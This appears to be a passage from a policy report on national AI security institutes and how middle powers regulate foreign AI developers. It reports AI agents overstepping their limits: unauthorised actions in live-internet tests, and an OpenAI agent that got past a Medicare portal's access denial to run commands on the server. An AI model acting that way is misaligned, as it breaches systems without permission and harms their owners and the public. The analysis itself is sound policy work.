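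The improvement from three to six is uncertain because ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a 37 per cent probability that two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much. There is stronger evidence that both versions can finish the attack, but this doesn't establish that they could break into a real company with a competent security team, which might notice the intrusion and respond.

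### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

The institute's second major result of 2026 came from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In July it published an account of 122 runs on the live internet. In ten of these runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Schwab and colleagues describe these actions as directed against real systems and people.

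The simulated attack tested what a model could do when told to attack. The July runs produced evidence of a different danger, that an agent may exceed its instructions while pursuing an ordinary goal. The 8 per cent figure applies only to those tasks and agents, and does not predict how often office assistants will misbehave. But even a rate a hundred times lower would matter if companies ran millions of agents.

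The institute's own tests caused the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar incidents the same month. In August, Meta disclosed that a mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A state body that tests agents therefore needs strong containment as well as good test questions, and its government may be held responsible for the damage if containment fails.

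### The value of the results to a government

Testing gives a government evidence about AI that doesn't come from the companies selling it. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered models released from 2022 to October 2025. UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings:

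- Models completed about 50 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than 9 per cent in 2023.
- In 2025 a model for the first time completed an expert-level cyber task, of a kind that requires up to ten years of experience.
- Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent two years earlier.
- Models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and they helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.

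A minister can use a trend like this more easily than a single score. If models are improving quickly at cyber tasks, a hospital system that takes months to repair known weaknesses is in growing danger even if nobody has attacked it. Narayan said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had cut the time the government takes to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute's findings are a good reason to do this work, though it is unclear how far they prompted it.

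Early access to a new AI model can give a government some weeks to search its own systems for flaws before others can use the model to find them. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The institute also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running AI tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. Burnham promoted the institute at the United Nations in September 2026 and wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" between countries on AI. Britain's technical staff qualify it for that role much better than the size of its market does.

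### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement of an international AI summit in Paris. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), which reproduces the announcement, says the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

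Observers took the change as a sign that the AI Security Institute would not work on freedom of speech or algorithmic bias, such as a recruitment program that treats women unfairly. The institute's leaders presented the narrower scope as an advantage. In its review of 2025, the institute described "a clearer, more focused remit".

There is a good case for specialising, because existing regulators can investigate a biased recruitment program but few could judge whether a model helps people make weapons. However, a government that takes work on bias away from its best-funded AI body should make sure another body has the money and skill to do it, and renaming the institute did not ensure that.

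The institute's work changed less than the name suggests, though its work on bias is the clearest loss. It still studies whether models behave as intended and whether people can control them, which are central questions of AI safety, as well as AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it published research on political persuasion, which found that extra training could make models up to 51 per cent more persuasive but also made them less accurate. In June 2026 it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask.

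### Institutes in other middle powers

Other countries have copied the idea with much less money. Most of the figures below date from when each institute was founded, and some are planned figures.

| | Start | Place in government | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information Technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff |
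| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | ₩10 billion to ₩20 billion a year; at least 30 staff |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | Possibly ₹200 million to start |
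| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years |

Canada's founding budget was a little over £5 million a year, before the 2026 strategy added to it, and Singapore's was just under £6 million. Each is less than a tenth of Britain's. An institute with this budget can do useful research and advise its government, but it would struggle to test every important model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks in the short time before release.

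The institutes' mandates also differ. Canada's evaluates models, as Britain's does. India's technology ministry consulted companies and universities in October 2024 and decided that the country's institute would focus on setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm, and would not regulate. The institute divides its projects among universities and other partners, and it plans to use Indian data that reflects the country's languages and social conditions.

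India's approach suggests that a small institute can add more by testing models in local languages than by repeating Britain's tests with a tenth of the money. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil, and a laboratory in London or San Francisco is less likely to discover the failure.

Where an institute is housed probably affects its work too. Singapore's is in a university and South Korea's is in a public research institute, which suits them to research and work on standards. Britain's is now close to the prime minister and recruits from the intelligence agencies, so it is better placed to handle secret information and get a minister's attention quickly.

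The European Union's AI Office, founded in May 2024, is part of the European Commission and enforces the parts of the AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and request changes. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU places a binding duty on developers concerning model evaluation.

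The other institutes can download open-weight models or pay to use commercial ones, much as any customer can, but they need the developer's consent for further access, such as seeing a model before its release. Britain has obtained pre-release access more often than most, thanks to its early start, staff and money. It has also made agreements with other institutes, including one with Australia in May 2026, and issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety in June. Such arrangements can spread knowledge of how to test models, but they don't oblige developers to provide them.

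### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Several had no institute yet. Kenya later joined and is the only African member.

The network exists largely because AI tests are hard to compare. Two institutes may give the same model different scores because one allows more attempts, provides better tools or grades the answers more strictly. A developer could then cite whichever result it prefers. If the institutes agree on methods, each can also rely on the others' work instead of repeating it.

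Members have run joint tests, including a July 2025 exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The exercise was meant to explore the problems of evaluating agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they act over many steps and may reach the same goal by different routes. The members met again in San Diego that December, during a large machine learning conference.

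The network changed its name in the same month to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "institutes" and "safety", the latter of which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. A technical name probably makes it easier for an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety to stay involved.

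American membership is valuable because American companies make most of the models, but it also limits what the network can become. In 2025 the US Commerce Department said that its renamed testing centre would represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Even if the members agree on how to measure a risk, one of the most important of them opposes foreign rules based on the measurement. In October 2026 the American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

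### The interruption of September 2026

Britain's access to American models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary process for US agencies to preview a model before any other "trusted partner" could see it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved organisations without giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

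Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

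The restriction did not stop all testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that his staff tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in what the industry can do. The Americans had either finished their own review of Astra first or made an exception.

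Britain regained its access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, which appears to start from Politico's report. By that time, approved organisations had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for about 40 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The White House interrupted the arrangement with only a request, and Britain had no legal claim to the models. The British institute's money and skill gave it little protection. The American testing centre has a fraction of the institute's budget, but the US government can ask to see American models first. Even a short delay may do more harm than it seems to, because testing a model before release is useful mainly when there is still time to fix the problems found.

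Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, and the national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They also want it to do more research on verifying AI systems and tracing agents' actions. The institute could do most of this without permission from the US government. These changes would make the institute more secure, but they wouldn't replace early warning about new models, the service other governments find hardest to get elsewhere.

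### Consent or a legal right

Even with full access, the institute can only advise. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work as invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but stresses that it is not a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents or any action when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap is the most serious because the public might never learn of such a disagreement. Almost all the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined lack the power to act on their own findings.

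The institute has faced this criticism almost since it was founded. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, members of parliament worried about reports that the AI institute could not get some companies' models before release, despite promises made at Bletchley Park. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued the same year in *Safety first?* that the voluntary approach did not provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. It wanted new legal powers and more tests of AI in the settings where people use it, since a test of the model alone may miss dangers that arise in a hospital or a bank.

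In its reply to an earlier parliamentary committee, the Labour government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government said it wanted to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the change might have protected the institute from abolition without giving it a right of access to any model. In November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

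Ministers reply that the voluntary system works. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, but said the institute already received recent frontier models before release, including Google DeepMind's. The institute says that cooperation also gives it a privileged view of how companies develop their models and lets it support their decisions about safety. Under a legal duty, companies might provide only the minimum that the law requires, and do so through their lawyers. Britain also has less power than the EU to impose such a duty because, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, it lacks the EU's ability to shape markets.

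The results so far support the ministers' case for voluntary access. It has led to tests of more than 30 models and to fixes before release, while most middle powers have no law that could have produced either. But this is partly because few governments have tried a legal duty, and the EU's is too recent for a fair comparison. The September interruption also weakens the ministers' case, since it came two months after Narayan cited the institute's access as a success.

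The Commons committee's proposal would keep much of the cooperation. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. The institute would supply technical evidence. Separation is sensible because a company's engineers may speak less openly to a tester who can ban their product. Some of the problem would remain, since the engineers would know that the tester's evidence could reach the regulator.

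Even if British law required AI companies to hand over their models, the White House could again ask an American company to withhold one. The company would then have to weigh its sales in Britain against its relations with its own government. Without such a law, it risks very little by refusing Britain.

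## Domestic rules and how far they reach foreign developers

A government can license a company in its own territory, inspect its offices and prosecute its directors. It can do little of this to a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou that sells access to a model over the internet. A middle power's main legal leverage over such a company is its power to restrict access to its own market. How well this works depends on the size of the market and whom the law applies to.

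### Developers and deployers

A law on AI can place duties on the developer, which trained the model, or on the deployer, the firm or public body that puts it to use. Suppose a bank in Nairobi builds a customer service chatbot on an American model. A law aimed at deployers might require the bank to check the chatbot's answers and tell customers they are talking to a machine. The authorities can enforce this easily, since the bank has a local office and already answers to a banking regulator. But the bank doesn't know how the American company trained the model and can't remove a dangerous ability from it.

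Only the developer can deal with some dangers at their source. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people may produce them in any country where the model is available. A duty on the developer addresses the cause, but it is harder to enforce when the developer is abroad.

Many governments don't make clear whether they mean an AI model or a complete system built on one. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 official definitions of general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI. Half describe a model, and only four describe a complete system. Only the EU separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer and its customer may each have reason to think a rule applies to the other.

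Five middle powers have dealt with the problem in different ways. The table shows their position in November 2026.

| | Main law or policy | Enforceable duties on developers of general-purpose models | Maximum fine for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, following principles from 2023 | None | None |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk management for the most powerful models | ₩30 million, after a grace period |
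| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Documentation for most models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Canada | Voluntary code, 2023 | None | None |

### Britain's sector regulators and missing bill

Britain regulates how AI is used, not the models themselves. A March 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, transparency and fairness, but no new powers. For instance, the medicines regulator was to handle AI in medical devices and the financial regulator AI in banks.

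Regulators with long experience of an industry can often judge a use of AI better than a new authority could, and firms take their advice seriously. In 2026 British financial supervisors issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. The statement creates no statutory duty, but Schwab and colleagues class it as enforceable because the supervisors have power over the firms they wrote to. That power is limited to the financial sector, so although supervisors can ask a bank how it would withstand an AI-assisted attack, they can't require an American developer to make its model less capable of attacking banks.

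Ritchie and colleagues note that British officials warned as early as 2021, in the National AI Strategy, that regulators in different sectors might contradict each other and have overlapping responsibilities. The strategy included a promise to consider whether Britain needed rules across all sectors.

Labour went further and won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not produced them by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

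Britain has binding law on some uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found 12 such provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act set up a national headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan. It contains no fines, but it tells companies to cooperate with the government's measures and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance.

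Schwab and colleagues count no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, presumably because the Act says little about such models specifically. Most of what Japan asks of AI companies is in guidance. Under a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, suppliers complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify the product before release and again after a major update to its model.

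A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was the screening of telecoms suppliers for national security, where the government issued guidance without naming its target and everyone understood it. This suggests that a country shouldn't be judged by its statutes alone, but it is one expert's view and describes a habit of Japanese business. An American developer that wants Japanese government contracts has a commercial reason to follow the purchasing guideline. Outside those contracts, it is less clear why a company based in California would treat guidance as an order.

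### South Korea's thresholds

South Korea is the only country in the study by Schwab and colleagues that has written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models on its own initiative. Its AI Basic Act (also called the Framework Act in English) was passed around the start of 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details.

The strictest duties concern a small class of models. A model belongs to it only if it meets all three of these conditions:

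- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it is among the most advanced models of its time;
- it could cause serious harm.

The company responsible must then identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Act refers to risk in general and to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. It doesn't mention the catastrophic dangers that worry most safety researchers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

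The Act also requires a foreign AI company to appoint a representative in South Korea if its worldwide revenue reaches ₩1 trillion, its AI sales in the country reach ₩10 billion, or it has a million Korean users a day. This gives officials someone in the country to contact and, if necessary, fine. The largest American developers easily exceed these thresholds.

The Act's fines are unlikely to worry foreign developers. The maximum is ₩30 million, roughly US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Ministers wanted to give companies time to adapt, and South Korean start-ups had complained that they weren't ready. The Act therefore influences foreign developers in 2026 mostly because they want to stay on good terms with the government.

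South Korea's Act and its decree also leave a gap in what developers must report, because they create no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice out for consultation in mid-2026 may supply one. Only financial companies have a channel, under voluntary guidelines that ask them to immediately report any AI incident that threatens the wider system to their supervisor.

### The European Union's rules for large models

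The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. Developers must also document their models, with some exceptions for open ones.

A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the South Korean figure, and the developer may try to prove that its model is an exception. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would thus normally fall in the EU's strict tier but outside South Korea's. Developers in the EU's strict tier must:

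- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and other attacks.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The law still lets developers do their own testing without an outside evaluator.

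A code of practice from 2025 explains in much more detail what a developer should do. It covers risks ranging from major accidents to loss of control over a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Schwab and colleagues point out that a company can cite the code to show it is complying, but only an official European technical standard would create a legal presumption that it is, and nobody has yet finished one for general-purpose models.

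In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was to delay duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery until August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid for companies that haven't signed it, but it lets some developers report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities.

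The delays mostly help companies that build or use particular AI applications, many of them European. The duties on large models, most of which come from abroad, stayed in force. The EU has therefore kept the part of its law that other middle powers would find hardest to copy.

### Canada's abandoned bill

Canada tried to pass a general AI law before the EU finished its own. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have set duties for "high-impact" AI systems but left the government to define that term later. Critics objected that Parliament would be approving a law without knowing what it would cover. The government proposed amendments in 2023 that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

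The Carney government chose not to bring back Canada's proposed general AI law. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues didn't expect a general law and said the government made this choice because it prioritizes commercial growth. The expert also thought Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. No Canadian law requires companies to report incidents or send models to the country's safety institute, since renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

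### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

An August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which they call a draft, shows how common each of these designs is across nineteen countries and territories and the EU. The sample was chosen to include every major region and a range of sizes, from France to Kenya. It isn't random, so the percentages describe only these twenty, not middle powers in general.

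Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and extracted the provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. If a full search found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded that as a finding. AI models helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

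The researchers found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding provisions, with 26 and 18 respectively, followed by Britain with 12 and South Korea with eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The gap between the number of provisions and their legal force is clearest in testing. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on testing, but only six are binding. In 90 of the 136, the company or agency may test its own system. Instruments often require a "safety test" without specifying what result would count as a failure.

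The study's abstract says that only the EU binds developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as a binding provision that reaches developers. Article 30 asks companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance. That is a weak duty, so the abstract is probably closer to the truth in practice. The final version should still correct one of the two statements.

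Of the eleven jurisdictions with a state evaluation body, only the EU lets that body act on its findings. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident, so developers can often keep the problems they discover to themselves.

These numbers warrant caution. The researchers recorded one provision for each relevant section of a document, so a strict ban counts the same as a minor formality. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They left out national security law and most laws that don't mention AI, even though fraud, for example, is illegal in all twenty jurisdictions whether or not it involves a chatbot. The 22 per cent figure therefore measures the share of AI policy that is binding, and it understates how much law applies to AI.

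Some non-binding measures can also be effective. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI, and a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but according to an expert on Chilean regulation, chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as such. Both successes involve local firms that deploy AI. The study contains no comparable case in which a middle power outside the EU changed how a foreign company trains a model.

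Agencies that borrow an older reporting system also inherit its rules for what must be reported. Schwab and colleagues observe that a model could fail badly without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, in which case existing reporting duties might not apply.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

Other middle powers might benefit from the EU's rules without passing their own, if developers find it easiest to follow those rules for all their customers. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law of 2016. Companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data to comply with it, and many then saw no point in running a second, less private system for everyone else.

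Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether this will happen with AI. Christoph, writing in 2026, argues that companies can comply with AI rules country by country much more easily than they could with privacy rules. The model is the expensive part, and it can be identical everywhere. The paperwork, such as risk assessments and disclosures, varies by country. A developer can give European customers the full set and give others the minimum their own laws require, at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

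Iradukunda (2025) uses the EU's code of practice to argue the opposite. Companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

The two arguments are each right about different duties. A report to the AI Office helps a Brazilian regulator only if someone sends it to Brazil. Safety training that makes a model refuse to help with a nerve agent applies wherever the model is used. Safeguards that developers run alongside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, fall between these two cases. A developer could in principle switch off a filter for one country, but most would save little by doing so, and it would hurt their reputations if anyone found out.

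A company may also respond to a strict law by withholding products from the EU. Meta held back some of its models from European customers in 2024, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. If that became common, European rules would not protect people outside Europe, and Europeans would lose access to useful products.

The EU's rules on models have hardly spread to other countries' legislation so far. Schwab and colleagues find that legislators abroad have borrowed the EU Act's category of high-risk uses, but none of the other jurisdictions has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. South Korea comes closest with its computing threshold. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted duties for developers but not enacted them. The Chilean government based its latest text closely on the EU Act, and universities, businesses and civic groups all opposed it at public hearings.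 Switzerland has mostly done without rules of its own and, according to the study's expert reviewers, relies on the EU law applying outside the EU.

Anton Leicht is sceptical about the whole approach. He thinks technology rules used to spread when few politicians paid attention to them, but that this has changed because the US government now treats control over its AI companies as a strategic interest. He expects the EU to find it politically difficult to punish a frontier developer. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and its first serious dispute with an American company will test his view better than the text of the law can.

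### The Medicare breach

Australia had no rules for foreign AI developers on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent tried to obtain non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

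When the portal denied it some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

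| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
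| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

The email reached the agency 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

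Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn how far the problem went. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

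### The rules that might have applied

Before the breach, Australia had chosen to rely on its existing laws, which the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. In July, ministers promised a "world-leading" set of national AI standards, but *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) focused mainly on the power and water that large data centres use and on artists' control over their work, and left safety priorities for later.

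A law on deployers would not have helped, because no Australian firm had deployed the agent. A law on models sold in Australia would have had a similar problem, because OpenAI was still testing this one. Even the EU Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most AI laws are written to address harm from products, but an agent with internet access can damage a foreign computer long before its maker sells it.

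A duty to report serious incidents might not have applied either. Schwab and colleagues use an international definition under which an incident is serious if it causes, for example, death, major disruption to critical infrastructure or a serious violation of rights. The Medicare breach caused none of these, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September described its impact as low, with no regulatory implications. The breach was still an important warning, because the same behaviour on a more sensitive system could have been disastrous. No jurisdiction in the study imposes a binding duty to report such near misses.

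It is less clear how criminal law applies. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not ruled one out. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended what the agent did.

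With few legal options, Australia relied on publicity. A Senate inquiry wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking them to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the October hearing and sent Kwon, who flew in and apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

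The pressure had some effect. Kwon said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during training tests. When another agent broke into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia got this improvement without a new law. But OpenAI can reverse a voluntary practice once the public loses interest, and a company with less to lose in Australia might not have apologised.

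### Australia's planned law

On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator. It will be able to fine companies for breaking safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents to the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian AI Safety Institute will assess the models. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027.

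They also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Some are weaker than the announcement. For instance, the review asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Officials will also consider a new crime of failure to prevent harm, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, a requirement that was the main obstacle in the Medicare case.

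The EU already has a regulator that can examine models and fine their developers, so Albanese was generous in calling Australia a first mover, though a crime of this kind would be unusual. Australia would also be the first country with a small, advisory safety institute to connect the institute's tests to a regulator with real powers. Assessing every important model would take much more money than the institute's founding budget. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people to do this work will come from.

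Like everyone else, the regulator will have trouble enforcing rules on developers abroad. OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, so it has reason to pay a fine. A developer with neither could ignore one, and Australia could then only block its service, which would not stop an AI agent from attacking from abroad. Fining a large American company could also strain relations with Washington, which Australia's ban on social media for teenagers has already tested.

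A reporting deadline would have helped less in the Medicare case than the public anger suggests. Even a strict one would have saved only about a month of the 83 days, because such deadlines normally run from the day a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI was unaware of what its agent had done for the rest of that time. The planned duty to keep safety controls in place during a model's development matters more, because it could force companies to monitor their agents as they work. The Australian government also needs to fix its own delay, since OpenAI's email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the AI Safety Institute.

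## The dispute over light-touch regulation

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing regulators, guidance and voluntary commitments, with few or no new binding duties on AI developers. Britain, Japan and Canada have all taken this approach to general-purpose models while also promising safety. Supporters think it keeps a country able to compete for AI businesses, while critics think it sacrifices the safety that the government claims to lead on.

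### The case for light regulation

Supporters of light-touch regulation argue that new rules raise the cost of building and selling AI, which drives investors and skilled people abroad. A country that loses them, they say, earns less from AI and has less say in how safe it is.

More than thirty founders and investors warned in a 2025 open letter that the EU AI Act risked creating "a fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment" that would "discourage investment", according to the start-up site Vestbee. OpenAI predicted in April 2025, in its reply to a British consultation on copyright, that investment in AI infrastructure "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development", and that talent would gather in the same places. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's passage to argue against it.

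In his plan for Britain, Matt Clifford expects the countries that build AI to decide how safe it is. Clifford Chance's *Unpacking the UK AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that he regards Britain's "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach" as an advantage over other jurisdictions. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, began the job by saying the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation.

Some evidence suggests that rules burden companies. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. The results suggested that at least 33 per cent of AI systems would fall in the Act's high-risk class, while the European Commission had assumed 5 to 15 per cent. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes another survey, in which a third of developers at small European technology companies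 said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60 per cent said they had not. These are companies' own accounts of rules they dislike. Some of the removed features may also have been unsafe, in which case the rules worked as intended.

Compliance costs usually burden small firms most, because a start-up may need the same lawyer and paperwork as a large company. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules have this effect, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Act added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and 90 per cent of small banks reported that compliance had become more expensive.

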